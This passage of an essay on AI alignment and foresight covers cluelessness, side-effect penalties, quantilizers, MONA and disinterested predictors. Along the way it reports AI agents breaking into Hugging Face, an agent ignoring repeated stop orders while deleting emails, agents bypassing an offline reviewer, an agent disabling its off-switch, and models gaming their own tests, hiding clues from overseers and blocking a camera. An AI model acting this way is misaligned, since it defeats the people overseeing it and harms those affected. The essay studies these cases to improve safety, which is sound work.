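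Negligence law avoids both problems by judging people on what they could have known. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank. Skipping a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than *P* × *L*, the probability of an accident times the loss it would cause. Suppose that checking an answer before posting it on a company forum takes $20 of an engineer's time, and that one unchecked answer in 1,000 leads to a data breach costing $100,000. The expected loss from not checking is $100, so the engineer should check. The engineer needs a rough probability of a breach, but doesn't have to foresee which colleague will read the post or what that colleague will do.

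The law sometimes assigns liability based on results. In many countries, a company that uses explosives must pay for any damage they cause, however careful it was. But this rule only determines who pays, so legislators could apply it to AI developers without deciding whether any AI system is aligned.

Some philosophers think that results also affect blame. Frick discusses this idea as "moral outcome luck" in *Dilemmas, Luck, and the Two Faces of Morality*. On this view, a drunk driver who kills a child deserves more blame than one who drove just as badly but hit nobody. Even if that is right, blame is a poor guide to whom to trust, because both drivers remain equally dangerous.

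### Cluelessness

Hand's formula needs at least a rough value for *P*, and some philosophers doubt that anyone has one for the long-term effects of an action. James Lenman started the modern debate in 2000 with an argument against consequentialism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* sets out the argument. Many actions affect which people are later born, and those people's actions have effects for centuries, so the consequences that anyone can foresee are "a drop in the ocean". If rightness depended on actual consequences, it would be almost impossible to know whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, which also changed who was born afterwards. But people do know that he acted wrongly, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

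Lenman starts from something like premise 1 but reaches a quite different conclusion from the argument about AI. He infers that actual consequences are the wrong test of an action, not that nobody can act rightly. The same reasoning applied to AI would count against outcome alignment as a definition, but not against intent alignment.

One possible reply in the MIT notes is to exclude consequences that come about through another person's free choice, so a shop that sells a knife doesn't cause the stabbing. Meta's spokesperson made a similar point about the employee who acted on the agent's wrong answer. According to the notes, this may be too narrow, because the reasons for relieving a famine don't seem to depend on whether a drought or a corrupt government caused it. Likewise, an AI developer has reason to prevent misuse it can foresee, even if someone else would be to blame.

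Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, agrees with Lenman that nobody can know which of two actions will in fact turn out better. Her example is helping an old lady across the road, which delays other people by a few seconds and so changes the children they conceive. Greaves rejects the ideas that such effects fade or cancel out. Suppose that helping is worth one unit of good and has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit. The later effects add up to about 80 units on average, for better or worse, and the chance that helping turns out better overall is only 50.4%.

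Yet the expected value of helping the old lady is still exactly one unit, because for every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which leaving her at the kerb does. Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness and thinks it gives no reason to act differently.

Greaves treats two possibilities as equally likely when no evidence favours either. This principle produces contradictions if people apply it to everything. For example, someone who knows nothing about the next book on a shelf could give it a 50% chance of being red, because it is either red or not, or a 10% chance, if there are ten possible colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version of the principle must be right, because the statistics of medical trials also depend on it.

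Cluelessness is *complex* when there are real reasons to expect long-term effects in both directions and no agreed way to weigh them. Free bednets save children from malaria, but they change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. AI systems will face similar cases. Großmann imagines a model that is writing a chat application and notices a previously unknown flaw in a popular encryption library. The model protects the application's users by avoiding the flawed function, but its odd workaround may show attackers where the flaw is.

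Greaves explores the idea that someone in this position should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If an action's expected benefit ranges from −3 to +5 depending on which probability is used, the calculation doesn't settle whether to take it. One rule for such cases permits both acting and not acting, and another permits neither. Greaves finds it more promising to say that there is no fact about which is permitted. None of these views helps anyone decide what to do. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem more widespread than she believes.

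Anthony DiGiovanni's recent essays on "unawareness" go further, stressing that people haven't even thought of many possible consequences. He argues that they can't assume the unknown effects cancel out, because discovering one should change what they expect of the rest. *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, a reply to DiGiovanni, explains that an impartial altruist has to count every morally relevant consequence, no matter how distant. DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruism gives nobody a reason to prefer one action to another. Another reply, *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, accepts that unknown unknowns are a serious problem, but recommends starting with the reasons for and against particular actions instead of estimating total welfare.

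DiGiovanni's conclusion applies only to agents that try to do the most good overall, and it doesn't affect rules such as honesty. Someone who asks an AI agent to correct a spreadsheet wants a correct spreadsheet and no obvious harm to anyone else. They aren't asking the agent to estimate the correction's long-term effects. Cluelessness would be a serious problem for an AI whose goal was to maximise the world's total welfare, which is one reason not to build such an AI.

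### Whether the premise proves too much

People can't foresee the long-term effects of their actions either. Greaves notes that complex cluelessness affects governments deciding whether to go to war or raise taxes, and individuals choosing a job or wondering whether to have children. Most people accept that they have to use their judgement, and she suggests that constant paralysis over such decisions would be close to a mental illness. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that Lenman's argument should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about the external world troubles people who believe it exists.

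A lack of foresight doesn't rule out alignment. If it did, no doctor could be aligned with a patient and no lawyer with a client. Patients have good reason to care whether a doctor is trying to help them or to sell them unnecessary operations, even when the doctor can't predict how treatment will turn out.

A defender of premise 3 can answer that people's poor foresight is tolerable only because people are limited in other ways. One doctor sees a few dozen patients a day, and different doctors make different mistakes. An AI model may advise millions of patients, and every copy can make the same mistake on the same day. It may also suggest treatments that no doctor has tried, so past experience helps little in judging them. This is a good answer, but it changes the premise to say that AI is dangerous because its mistakes could spread too far before anyone corrected them. How much foresight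 AI needs then depends on how hard those mistakes are to correct.

### Acting well without long foresight

The simplest way to act acceptably in an unpredictable world is to follow rules. The OpenAI agents, for example, did not need to predict the consequences of breaking into Hugging Face to determine that they should not do it.

But rules cover only the kinds of action that somebody thought of, and permitted actions can combine to do harm. Großmann describes a small group of hackers whose target uses software they don't know. An AI system explains how the software is organised, interprets some logs and adapts the group's code. It would rightly do all of this for an honest engineer. With this help, the group may succeed in an attack that it would otherwise have abandoned.

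Feedback can replace a long prediction with a series of short ones. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast, because it measures the temperature and reacts. Societies do something similar, but more slowly. Manufacturers introduced CFCs around 1930 as safe gases for refrigerators, and nobody foresaw that they would damage the ozone layer. Chemists warned of the danger in 1974, governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the ozone layer is now recovering.

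That correction worked because the damage took decades to build up and could heal. If harm doubles every *d* hours and people take *T* hours to notice and stop it, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*). If they take a day, harm that doubles daily grows by a factor of 2, while harm that doubles hourly grows by a factor of almost 17 million.

An agent called OpenClaw illustrates the problem of speed on a small scale. Intelligibberish's *The Alignment Director's Inbox* reports that an AI alignment director named Yue had told the agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails in bulk. It continued after she told it three times to stop, so she had to run to her computer and shut it down. The agent disobeyed her rather than failing to foresee a consequence, but an unintended error at that speed would also have happened too fast for her to prevent the damage. The agent moved the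 emails to the trash or an archive, from which people can usually recover them, but she could not have got them back if it had been sending them to strangers.

Agents may also be able to repair harm that they have caused. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) opens with an agent that downloads a routine update from a software company's official server. Every step looks safe when the agent takes it, but attackers have taken over the server, and the update makes the computer join attacks on others.

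Li and colleagues studied what people want from a repair by collecting 1,130 judgements, each comparing two recovery plans for an invented incident. People tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. The researchers trained a small model on these judgements and had it choose among ten plans that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025, wrote for each incident. They tested the combination on BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a virtual computer. In one task, an agent has posted a file of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel instead of a private one. The researchers estimate that human judges prefer repairs guided by the small model to those of Claude alone 67% of the time. The figure was 61% when another model chose the plans using written criteria.

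These scores measure which repairs people preferred, not how much harm the agents undid. Deleting the message doesn't help if somebody has already copied the file. Li and colleagues accept that some damage is irreversible. They also assume that the harm has already been detected, but the agent that installed the malicious update hadn't detected a problem. Two people judging the same pair of repair plans agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

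If correction fails when harm is irreversible, an agent can try to avoid irreversible actions. Großmann cites a 2020 proposal by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues to design agents that preserve their ability to carry out other tasks in future. Such an agent would walk around a vase instead of knocking it over, even if it didn't know what anyone wanted the vase for. Großmann accepts that this can reduce side effects in controlled settings, but thinks it is much harder in society. The options lost through a leaked document or a ruined reputation are harder to identify than those lost when a vase breaks. Useful work, such as signing a contract, also closes options. Waiting can close them too, as when a surgeon postpones an operation to keep every option open and may then lose the chance to operate.

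An agent can also ask a person what to do. Christiano expects an aligned AI to weigh how important a decision is, how confident it is in its own guess, and how annoying a question would be. If *q* is the chance that the guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the burden of interrupting, the agent should ask whenever *qL* is greater than *c*. This is Hand's formula with a question as the precaution. But the agent has to notice that it might be wrong, and the person may not know the answer either. People can tell an agent what they want, which is what intent alignment needs, but they can't predict consequences any better than anyone else. Someone who has to approve hundreds of actions an hour will also stop reading them.

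An agent that relies on these methods still needs enough foresight to recognise, before it acts, which actions could do harm that people can't undo or that happens too fast for them to respond. Premise 3 is true in this limited form. How much foresight the agent needs depends on what it can do. It needs very little if it can only draft emails for someone to check, and a great deal if it can order the synthesis of a virus.

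### Proofs that hold relative to a world model

For the most dangerous systems, some researchers want strong guarantees in advance. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining a mathematical world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

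Dalrymple and colleagues seem to accept premise 3, because their world model has to cover every potential effect that matters to the specification, though it doesn't have to predict which one will occur. They suggest modelling people as a set of things they might do, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. At Meta, the model would have included both a colleague who ignored the agent's post and one who followed its advice, and the verifier would have approved the post only if neither could expose private data. But a person could do almost anything with almost any advice, so a verifier that allows for every reaction will block a lot of harmless help.

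Some world models are also more trustworthy than others. Dalrymple and colleagues rank a causal model that human experts have fully checked well above a neural network that simulates the world in ways nobody understands. Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that writing one by hand may not be possible for an economy or a sensitive ecosystem, in which case machine learning would have to produce the model.

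Writing the specification is just as hard. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice requires a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on so many facts. This is the problem in premise 1. A rule that it must never give advice it *believes* to be harmful faces the problem in premise 2, because it requires a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs.

Dalrymple and colleagues also consider the objection that the world is too complex or chaotic to model. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a system proved safe in the model for *n* steps will be safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* at one in 1,000, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is only about 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an *ε* of about one in 100,000.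 Somebody has to estimate *ε* from evidence about a world that keeps changing, because the proof doesn't supply it.

They add that the objection would count against every method of making AI safe, since all of them rest on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes these assumptions explicit. Großmann answers that it is a strong assumption that a model of an open environment will be accurate enough. He is right, and this limits what the proofs can guarantee, but it isn't a reason to prefer methods that leave the same assumptions unstated.

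### Failures at scale

Many people would settle for less than a proof, and Großmann agrees that approximate alignment is good enough for many applications. But if AI agents take a billion actions a day and one in ten million goes wrong, there are 100 failures a day, or 36,500 a year.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the failures are. People would probably make far more mistakes in a billion actions, and most mistakes are easy to fix. But if one failure in a million is a catastrophe, a catastrophe happens every 10,000 days on average, or about every 27 years. A second check that independently caught 99.9% of failures would leave one failure every ten days and one catastrophe every 27,000 years. If the check tends to miss the same things as the system, it will catch far fewer.

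Developers can measure the rate of ordinary failures by random testing. Rare catastrophes are harder to measure this way, because showing with 95% confidence that a group of systems causes fewer than one per 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years of operation without one. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that these rates hold only while conditions stay the same. For example, a self-driving car may have an excellent safety record until other drivers get used to it and start driving more aggressively around it.

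Großmann adds that a single failure can affect many other systems, for example if an AI copies itself. If every failure causes *R* more on average, the total is 1/(1 − *R*) times the original number as long as *R* is below 1. The 100 daily failures become 200 if *R* is 0.5, and 1,000 if it is 0.9. If *R* is 1 or more, the expected number keeps growing until something stops it.

Anyone who says that approximate alignment is enough for AI in general must therefore explain what will prevent or contain the worst failures.

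### The dilemma about hostile AI

Premises 1 and 3 create a problem for people who fear a hostile AI. If an AI needs long foresight to become powerful, then unpredictability limits a hostile AI too, and its plans will go wrong like everyone else's. If it can become powerful without long foresight, by reacting to events as they come, then an aligned AI may be able to avoid disasters in the same way. Unpredictability alone does not make AI dangerous in either case.

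An online essay, *Alignment being impossible might be better than it being really difficult*, suggests that a hostile AI would face limits of its own. It considers an AI that secretly sends tiny robots into people's brains to control their neurons. The AI would need detailed and constantly changing information about every brain, probably too much for one system to hold. It would have to let other systems make many decisions on the spot, and these might need so much independence that it would have to align them with its own goals. If alignment is impossible, the AI couldn't rely on them. One commenter objects that alignment is probably a matter of degree, with better methods making it safe to delegate to more powerful systems. The essay concedes that an AI could be very dangerous while doing much simpler things.

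Dalrymple and colleagues see the dilemma as a reason for optimism. Many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. If an AI can be that powerful, they reason, it must also be possible to build world models accurate enough for safety.

Causing harm and preventing it often take different knowledge, contrary to what this argument assumes. An attacker needs to find only one weakness to shut down a power grid, while its defenders have to deal with all of them. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success and failures don't set the attacker back, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Destruction also requires less detailed knowledge, since an arsonist doesn't need to know which wall will fall first, so a world model good enough for an attack may be far too crude for a proof of safety.

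Other differences favour the well-meaning system. It can ask for help openly, and it can usually refuse a task whose effects it doesn't understand, although an AI that already runs a power grid can't avoid harm by doing nothing. A hostile AI has to carry out its plan while people try to stop it, and a failed attempt may expose it, so it will rarely be able to try 300 times.

A hostile AI also searches for harmful actions, whereas a well-meaning one causes harm only by accident. When a well-meaning AI's unforeseen effects are as likely to help as to hurt, they are a case of simple cluelessness and give no reason to expect harm on balance. Some effects do lean towards harm, as supporters of substrate-needs convergence claim about self-sufficient machines, but people can study a consistent tendency and try to correct it.

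The dilemma is therefore a good reply to fears of a long, elaborate plot, but it does little to answer fears of a quick, destructive act. An AI that helps someone release a dangerous virus doesn't have to predict who will catch it. Whether it can do such damage depends much more on its knowledge and the equipment it can use than on how far ahead it can predict.

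## Limiting how far an AI system plans and acts

Developers who can't predict where an agent's actions will lead can still change how it chooses them. They can penalise it for disturbing its surroundings, have it settle for a good action instead of searching for the best one, or train it one step at a time. They can also build a system that only makes predictions. All of these methods restrict the system's capabilities without reducing its knowledge. They help against unpredictable consequences only if they require less foresight than predicting the harm itself would.

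### Penalising side effects

An *impact penalty* lowers an agent's reward when it changes things that its task didn't call for, without anyone having to list those things beforehand. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use this formula at each step:

total reward = task reward − *β* × *d*(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state that the designer compares the world with, *d* measures how far the world has moved from it, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure is *relative reachability*. For each of the *N* possible states of the world, it asks how much harder that state has become to reach, and then takes the average:

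*d* = (1/*N*) Σ max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0)

In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the agent can get to state *s* and 0 if it can't. Suppose an agent has to cross a room with a vase in the way. The world has four states, because the agent can be at either end and the vase can be intact or broken. While the vase is intact, the agent can reach all four. Once it is broken, the agent can reach only two, so *d* is 2/4, or 0.5. If *β* is 1 and the shortcut through the vase saves time worth 0.1, the agent walks around the vase. But if the task is to make an omelette and success is worth 10, a similar penalty for breaking the eggs won't stop the agent from breaking them.

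Older methods that penalised any irreversible change gave the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for a hundred, but each additional vase adds less than the one before. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so breaking *k* vases gives *d* = 1 − 2^−*k*, which is 0.5 for one vase and 0.999 for ten. The next ninety add less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which might help.

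The choice of baseline matters even more. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one test, an agent in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. If the agent instead compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it may undo its own good work. One agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step avoided both problems, but this baseline can fail when doing nothing would itself cause harm. A self-driving car that did nothing on a winding road would crash and spill the passenger's coffee, so the car isn't penalized for spilling the coffee while driving.

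The method requires the agent to know what would have happened without its action and which states it could still reach. In these experiments the researchers gave it a perfect model of a tiny grid world, and they say the exact calculation isn't feasible in anything more complex. An agent that could do this calculation for a real office could already predict most of what, according to premise 1, it can't.

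Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of all states with a short list of random goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue those goals:

*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

Here *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect on goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards counting for less, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose two random goals are worth 10 and 6 to the agent if it does nothing. Shoving a crate into a corner leaves the first at 10 but reduces the second to 0, because the second goal requires moving the crate. The penalty is 6/16, or 0.375, before weighting by *λ*. A gentler action that leaves the values at 9 and 6 has a penalty of 1/16. With *λ* at 0.67, the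 researchers' default, and a task worth 1, shoving the crate scores 0.75 and the gentler action scores 0.96.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is based on the idea that an action that ruins many random goals will probably also ruin the goal people really have, even if nobody wrote that goal down. In one test, five random goals were enough. The full version of AUP avoided the side effect in all five small puzzles, while an ordinary learning agent avoided it in two.

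One of those puzzles shows how much foresight AUP can need. The agent shuts down unless it disables its off-switch in one of the first two steps. Suppose its only extra goal earns 1 point for each step it stays switched on, and each later step counts for 0.996 times the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, even though the choice is between running indefinitely and shutting down. A version of AUP without a model of its surroundings failed this test for that reason. The version that passed used a perfect model to simulate what would follow if it did nothing after the current step, up to the ninth step.

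A high penalty also makes an agent useless. In these puzzles, finishing the task ended the game and cut off every random goal, so the agent's reward for finishing was 1 − *λ*. When *λ* was above 1, that reward was negative and the agent never finished.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP in a harder setting, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules, and an agent can disturb them just by walking past, sometimes with chaotic results. A small neural network generated a single extra goal from random exploration, and the agent practised it for a million steps. On a task in which new cells kept appearing at random, the agent caused 39% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty and earned 111% of its reward. On the other three tasks it caused about 28%, 63% and 75% of the side effects,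 and in the 63% case it also earned less than the unpenalised agent. A cruder agent, penalised for every changed cell, usually earned nothing on the task with random changes. With a high enough penalty, the AUP agent stopped moving.

So an agent can avoid much of the damage in a chaotic world without predicting every cell. This counts against the strongest reading of premise 1, but the agent practised in the same game for millions of steps and could do damage while it learned. AUP also measures the agent's own options, not other people's. When the Meta employee followed an agent's wrong answer and exposed company data, that agent could still do almost everything it could before, so AUP would probably have penalised the post very little. Turner (2022) also says that the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* offers no method that reliably stops AI agents from seeking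 power.

### Adjusting the penalty after mistakes

A badly chosen *λ* makes the agent either careless or inactive. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) set *λ* based on the agent's record. They also replace the random goals with a panel of overseers, such as smaller AI models. An action's penalty depends on how much the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for a safe default action.

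After each action, *λ* changes by *η* × (*ℓ* − *α*). The loss *ℓ* is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, *α* is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and *η* sets the size of the adjustments. With *η* at 0.3 and *α* at 5%, one harmful action raises *λ* by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions offset one harmful one, so *λ* stays level when one action in 20 is harmful. If harm is more frequent than that, *λ* rises until the agent falls back on its default. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm can't exceed *α*, even if an adversary chooses the situations. They assume that the default is harmless, that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it, and that somebody observes each harm.

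The test used 300 real software problems. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, with different amounts of effort. For the most thorough one, there was a 50% chance that the agent was secretly told to plant a security flaw. Ten overseers running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 saw each solution and a few random files from the project. Always using the thorough solution solved 29.0% of the problems but accepted a planted flaw in 55.0% of them, while always using the minimal solution solved 12.0% and accepted none. With a 5% target, the system accepted flaws in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3%.

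The system met its safety target but lost most of the benefit of the extra effort. Overseers that recognised every planted flaw could have preserved more of that benefit by letting the system use the thorough solution whenever it was clean and the minimal one otherwise. That would have solved roughly 20% of the problems, assuming the flaws were unrelated to how hard a problem was. The loss was much smaller in a text adventure game with many chances to lie, steal and betray. With a target of 15%, ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% and the score stayed about the same. With a target of 5%, they fell to 6.2% and the score dropped by about a quarter.

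This method relies on feedback, so nobody has to predict which actions are harmful. But the feedback shows that *λ* is too low only when something goes wrong. Overman and Bayati accept that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

Feedback and penalties also change how AI agents treat each other's requests. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave two agents separate tasks in the same collection of software. Each agent could edit only the files it owned and had to ask a reviewer for any other change. When the researchers took the reviewer offline, the agents often got around this by editing their own files for each other, which the researchers call a "favour". No favour broke an access rule, but some broke software belonging to an absent third team. In the tasks that tested for this, 43.7% of favours across four models broke the third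 team's software, although a safe way to help always existed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused almost no harm, while the rate for Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 75% in one version of the test.

The researchers tried several remedies with one model, GPT-6 Luna, in 20 runs of ten tasks each. One remedy penalised favours that harmed the absent team, and two others gave the agents reports of the failures they had caused.

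| Remedy | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm | Harmful favours per 100 tasks | Requesting agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34 | 77.5% |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17 | 70.5% |
| Report listing recent edits | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21 | 83.0% |
| Report naming the edit at fault | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18 | 83.5% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours but also made the agents less helpful. The more precise report reduced harmful favours about as much, and the agents helped more often. With only 20 runs of one model, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

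Unlike relative reachability and AUP, this penalty applied to harm that the researchers could measure, because the absent team had left tests for its software. Outside an experiment, the people an agent harms may not have written tests. Choudhury and colleagues also describe an ideal rule that would allow a favour only after a reliable check that it would harm nobody else. They didn't test this rule, and the check would require identifying everyone who depended on the file.

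The researchers also tried a much simpler rule that needed no such knowledge, telling agents to edit only what their own tasks required. This stopped all favours, including harmless ones, so the requesting agent was stuck until the reviewer came back. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer only reduced the share of tasks with favours from 86% to 61%, because file owners saw the requests in a shared channel and volunteered. About 44% of those favours still did harm.

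### Choosing a good action instead of the best one

An agent that searches for the highest-scoring action tends to find actions its designers forgot to forbid. In a paper presented in 2016, Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed that agents should search less hard. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an AI that is meant to reduce cancer rates and does so by making people die of something else first. Few people would try this, so an agent that stays close to what people do is unlikely to try it either.

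Taylor's design, the *quantilizer*, starts from a base distribution *D* over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by score and keeps the top fraction *q*, measured by probability under *D*. If *q* is 0.01, it keeps the highest-scoring actions that together make up 1% of that probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to *D*.

This gives a guarantee that is easy to derive. The actions it keeps have a total probability of *q* under *D*. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each by *q*, and every other action gets a probability of 0. (An action on the boundary may get something in between.) So the probability *Q*(*a*) that it takes any action *a* is at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. If *c*(*a*) is the cost of the action, and no cost is negative, then:

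expected cost = Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

The last sum is the expected cost of the base behaviour, so a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the people it imitates. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to choosing from a heap of apples with one rotten apple. In a heap of 1,000, a random choice has a 0.1% chance of being the rotten one. If a faulty score ranks the rotten apple first, an agent that takes the top apple always gets it, but one that picks at random from the top 1% gets it only 10% of the time.

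The proof holds for any cost function, including one nobody has thought of. The designer needs to know only that the base behaviour is safe on average, not which actions are dangerous or why. This method comes closer to answering premise 1 than any other in this section.

The guarantee is still weak for systems that act often. If the base behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe and *q* is 0.01, the bound allows a chance of up to one in 10,000 per decision, or one expected catastrophe in 10,000 decisions. A person making 20 such decisions a day would take 500 days to make 10,000, but a popular AI system could make that many within minutes.

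The guarantee gets weaker still when harm takes several steps. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions, each of which people take 1% of the time, independently of the others. People then cause it once in a million attempts. If those actions are the top 1% at each step, a quantilizer that chooses one step at a time will take all three every time. MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A quantilizer that chose whole plans would keep the risk at or below one in 10,000, but it would need a base distribution of whole plans, and it couldn't adapt as events unfolded.

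The same inequality also makes the system less useful, because it applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If a person would have a certain brilliant idea once in a billion tries, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will have it at most once in ten million. Lowering *q* makes the system more capable but weakens the guarantee by the same factor. *Embedded Agency* warns that performance may seem to improve as designers lower *q*, until the system suddenly fails.

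It also asks where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. Human behaviour is the obvious choice, but its safety record comes from people acting at human speed and scale, not from millions of copies of one system. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to make the systems it builds quantilizers. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to an unrestricted optimiser if doing so would be highly unusual under the base distribution. But software engineers build optimisers all the time, so it might not be unusual under a distribution based on their work.

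Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization in three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its score measured only how far it leaned forwards. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than agents trained to maximise the score in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with *q* at 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task in which the guarantee applied. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of examples, so they only approximated the design in the proof.

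### Learning one step at a time

A more direct way to limit planning is to make later rewards count for less. If each step counts for 0.9 times the one before, a reward 22 steps away counts for about a tenth as much as an immediate one. An agent like this has little reason to gather power for later use, but it also has little reason to avoid later harm, just as a factory manager who is leaving next month may not worry about next year's pollution.

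In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a method meant to avoid this drawback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task strengthens all the earlier steps that led to it. If tampering with a sensor in step 3 produces a high score in step 20, training makes the tampering more likely, even if no human would recognise it as tampering. Under MONA, each step earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how promising the step looks, so later results don't affect the training of earlier steps.

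For example, suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its final score depends on passing its own tests. Thorough tests get an approval score of 0.6 and lead to a final score of 0.5. Trivial tests get an approval score of 0.4 and lead to a final score of 1.0. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so trivial tests earn a higher total, 1.4 compared with 1.1. MONA uses only the approval score for the first step, so the model learns to write thorough tests, which lead to a better program despite the lower final score.

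Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with a language model. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass, but MONA didn't. In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loans using its own summaries. The reward was biased by nationality, and ordinary training led the model to hide clues about nationality in the summaries. MONA prevented this too. In a third experiment, set in a small grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The agent given ordinary training learned to block the camera and push in more boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one and stopped.

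In all of these experiments, the overseer only had to refrain from approving the first step of a plan whose purpose it didn't understand. It didn't have to detect the trick. This helps against premise 2 because it removes the reward for schemes that nobody can understand. The attack on Hugging Face was a plan of this type, since breaking in was useful to the agents only as a way to get a better score later. But METR did not investigate how training had produced that behaviour, so it is unclear whether MONA would have prevented it.

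MONA does much less to address premise 1. It shifts looking ahead from the AI to the overseer, who has to judge which steps are promising and will miss the same distant consequences as anyone else. An overseer might well have approved a forum post with a plausible technical answer. The method also doesn't stop a system from cheating within a single step. And it fails if overseers wait to see the results before they approve a step, because later rewards then influence earlier steps again.

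Its drawback is that the system can't learn a good long-term strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that experts at first took for a mistake. A version of AlphaGo that needed the experts' approval for each move would probably not have learned to play it. For tasks in which people can recognise good steps, such as most office work, the loss in performance may be small.

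### Predicting without acting

The most drastic restriction of this kind is to build a system that doesn't pursue goals at all. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world but have no preferences about what happens in it. Its central part is a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a mathematical case for the predictor's safety.

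The proposal depends on distinguishing forecasting consequences from learning to cause them. The predictor may forecast what people will do after reading its answer, but it learns from a fixed set of data and is never rewarded for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor "disinterested". By contrast, developers also train today's chatbots on whether people liked their answers, which rewards the chatbots for influencing the reader.

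The training data also need preparation. A language model that learns to continue human writing may pick up human drives along with knowledge. Bengio and colleagues would therefore rewrite most texts as records of who said what. The sentence "I must not let them switch me off" would become the fact that a certain character said it in a certain novel. The predictor then learns to explain why someone would say this instead of learning to say it. Bengio and colleagues state what this preparation has to achieve but don't provide a finished procedure.

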